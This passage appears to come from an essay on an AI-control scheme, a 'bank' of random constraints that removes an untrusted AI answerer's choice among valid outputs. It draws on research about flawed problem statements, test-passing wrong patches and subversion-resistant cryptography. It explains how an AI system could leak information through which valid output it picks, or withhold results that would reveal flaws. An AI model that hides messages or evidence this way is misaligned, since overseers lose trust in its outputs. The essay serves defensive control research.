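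A correct answer to a flawed question may be worthless. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open. Mathematicians graded 200 of its solutions and found 63 technically correct, but only 13 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50 relied on a flawed or misread statement of the problem, often one with a trivial solution. In one case the error was in Erdős's own paper. If the bank's rules had a similar flaw, random constraints would select one of the worthless answers.

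An AI system may not notice such errors even when it checks its own work. *AI4SLT* (2026), which describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning, reports three wrongly stated goals that the AI missed in several rounds of review. A human found them by constructing counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends that people review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

The bank therefore has to separate the roles. The answerer should not write the rules, the answer format or the test program, or supply the count that determines k. People who know what the server is for should prepare and review all of these. Once the materials are final, someone else throws the dice, and the answerer sees the question only after that. If the engineers need an AI system's help with the rules, it should not be a copy of the answerer, which would probably favour the same configurations.

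The answerer can still be useful as a critic if it points out bad configurations that the current rules allow. The engineers can check each example and write the new rule themselves. The answerer still has some influence even then, because it chooses which flaws to mention.

### When the typical valid answer is bad

Christiano's example of cancer cures that also wipe out humanity is an extreme case of a question whose typical answer is harmful. If nine out of ten valid configurations were harmful, a configuration that alone survived twenty-one constraints would be harmful at least 82 percent of the time. More constraints or better random bits would not help, so the bank would have to change its rules.

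Research on automatic bug fixing shows how rare good answers can be among those that pass a test. In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) studied SPR and Prophet, two programs that try many small changes to faulty software to find one that passes a set of tests, on 69 real bugs from eight open-source projects. Where the programs could find a correct change, wrong changes that passed the tests were typically hundreds to a thousand times as common. For the programming language PHP, which had at least ten times as many tests as any other project, wrong changes that passed were only tens of times as common.

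A random choice among the passing changes would therefore usually be wrong. Prophet did much better by ranking changes according to what it had learned from successful human fixes. In its standard configuration, it could produce a correct change for 19 of the bugs, and the first change to pass the tests was correct for 15 of these. So if an answerer is honest and has good judgement, taking away its choice can make its answers usually wrong when they would have been usually right.

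Even answers that an AI system picks itself can fall short of what people want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the code changes by AI agents from mid-2024 to late 2025 that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't treat this as a fundamental limit on their ability. A passing change chosen at random would probably do worse, since nothing would favour readable code or a sensible design.

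The bank can still get any quality it can measure by making it part of the test. Suppose it accepts only the 4,096 configurations, out of a million, that are cheapest to run. Thirteen constraints then leave half a survivor on average, as twenty-one did for the full million, and any survivor is sure to be cheap to run. But configurations that skip security checks may be cheaper to run. If all 1,024 harmful ones are among the cheapest 4,096, requiring a low cost raises their share to one in four.

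To find out what a typical answer looks like, the engineers could run several rounds of isolation and study the survivors without using any of them. If a flaw affects a third of all valid configurations, the chance that ten uniformly random ones all lack it is less than 2 percent. This works only if the engineers can recognise the flaw and the system doesn't withhold the survivors that would reveal it.

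### Unique outputs in cryptography

Cryptographers want unique outputs for a similar reason. *Security of Symmetric Encryption against Mass Surveillance* (Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway, 2014) considers an agency that secretly replaces the encryption program on people's computers. Recipients still use the original decryption program, so the ciphertexts (encrypted messages) must decrypt correctly or someone will notice.

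Many encryption programs use fresh random bits for each message, so a message has many valid ciphertexts. The replacement program can use this to leak the user's key. It picks the random bits so that a function of the ciphertext that only the agency can compute equals the next bit of the key. After 128 messages, the agency can read off a 128-bit key. Seven random bits per message are enough, and users can't detect the bias from the ciphertexts even if they know their own keys. The bank's AI system could send messages through its choice of configuration in much the same way.

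The remedy is a scheme with unique ciphertexts. Once the key, any accompanying data and the decryption program's current state are fixed, at most one ciphertext decrypts to a given message. The state can be a message counter, so the same message can have a different ciphertext each time. Bellare and colleagues prove that if the replacement program's ciphertexts always decrypt correctly, even an agency with unlimited computing power can't distinguish them from honest ones at all. The replacement has only one acceptable string to send, so it must send what the honest program would have sent.

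The guarantee depends on how many strings the test accepts, as it does for the bank, so it isn't enough for the honest program to work without randomness. The honest program would then produce one ciphertext per message, but the decryption program might accept others, and a program that replaced it could choose among those.

Ateniese, Magri and Venturi (2015), in *Subversion-Resilient Signatures*, prove a similar result for digital signatures. In many signature schemes, a tampered program can leak the signing key even if each signature uses only one random bit. But if each message has only one valid signature, and the tampered program almost always produces a signature that passes verification for every message, the tampering gives an attacker almost no advantage.

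The condition has to cover every message, because a tampered program could sign normally except for one secret message, for which it outputs the key. Tests on random messages would almost never reveal this, but an attacker who can get that message signed learns the key. Ateniese and colleagues show that unique signatures still protect against such programs if the attacker sees only signatures of random messages. Neither paper's result covers other ways to leak information, such as the timing of messages and random values elsewhere in a protocol, which Bellare and colleagues mention.

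Ateniese and colleagues also describe a defence that doesn't need unique signatures. A trusted filter checks each signature and replaces it with a random valid signature of the same message. The filter must shut down permanently if it receives an invalid signature. This defence works only for schemes in which anyone can turn one valid signature into a random one. The bank could randomize notes and idle settings in this way, but it has no way to turn one valid configuration into a random one that makes the server behave differently.

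These schemes are designed to have exactly one valid output, which the honest program can easily compute because it has the key. The bank has to rely on chance for uniqueness and on the AI system to find the surviving string. The cryptographic results also protect a message the user has already chosen, while the bank is asking the system to supply the content.

A checker who only needs to know that an answer exists can avoid the problem of content. Chakraborty, Prabhakaran and Wichs (2020), in *Witness Maps and Applications*, define a unique witness map, which turns every valid answer to a question into the same proof that a valid answer exists. If a trusted filter applied such a map to the AI system's proof and released only the result, the system could control whether a proof came out but not which one. Readers would learn that the theorem is true without seeing the reasoning. For the bank's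 question, they would learn that a valid configuration exists but not what it is.

The filter has to apply the map itself because, as Chakraborty, Prabhakaran and Wichs point out in *A Map of Witness Maps*, the map gives only one proof but the program that verifies proofs may accept exponentially many others. The known construction also relies on strong cryptographic assumptions, and someone with enough computing power might forge a proof of a false statement. If every problem in NP had a map that ruled out false proofs completely and left only one acceptable proof of each true statement, then NP would equal UP, the class of problems in which every "yes" has exactly one valid witness, and most experts doubt that the two are equal.
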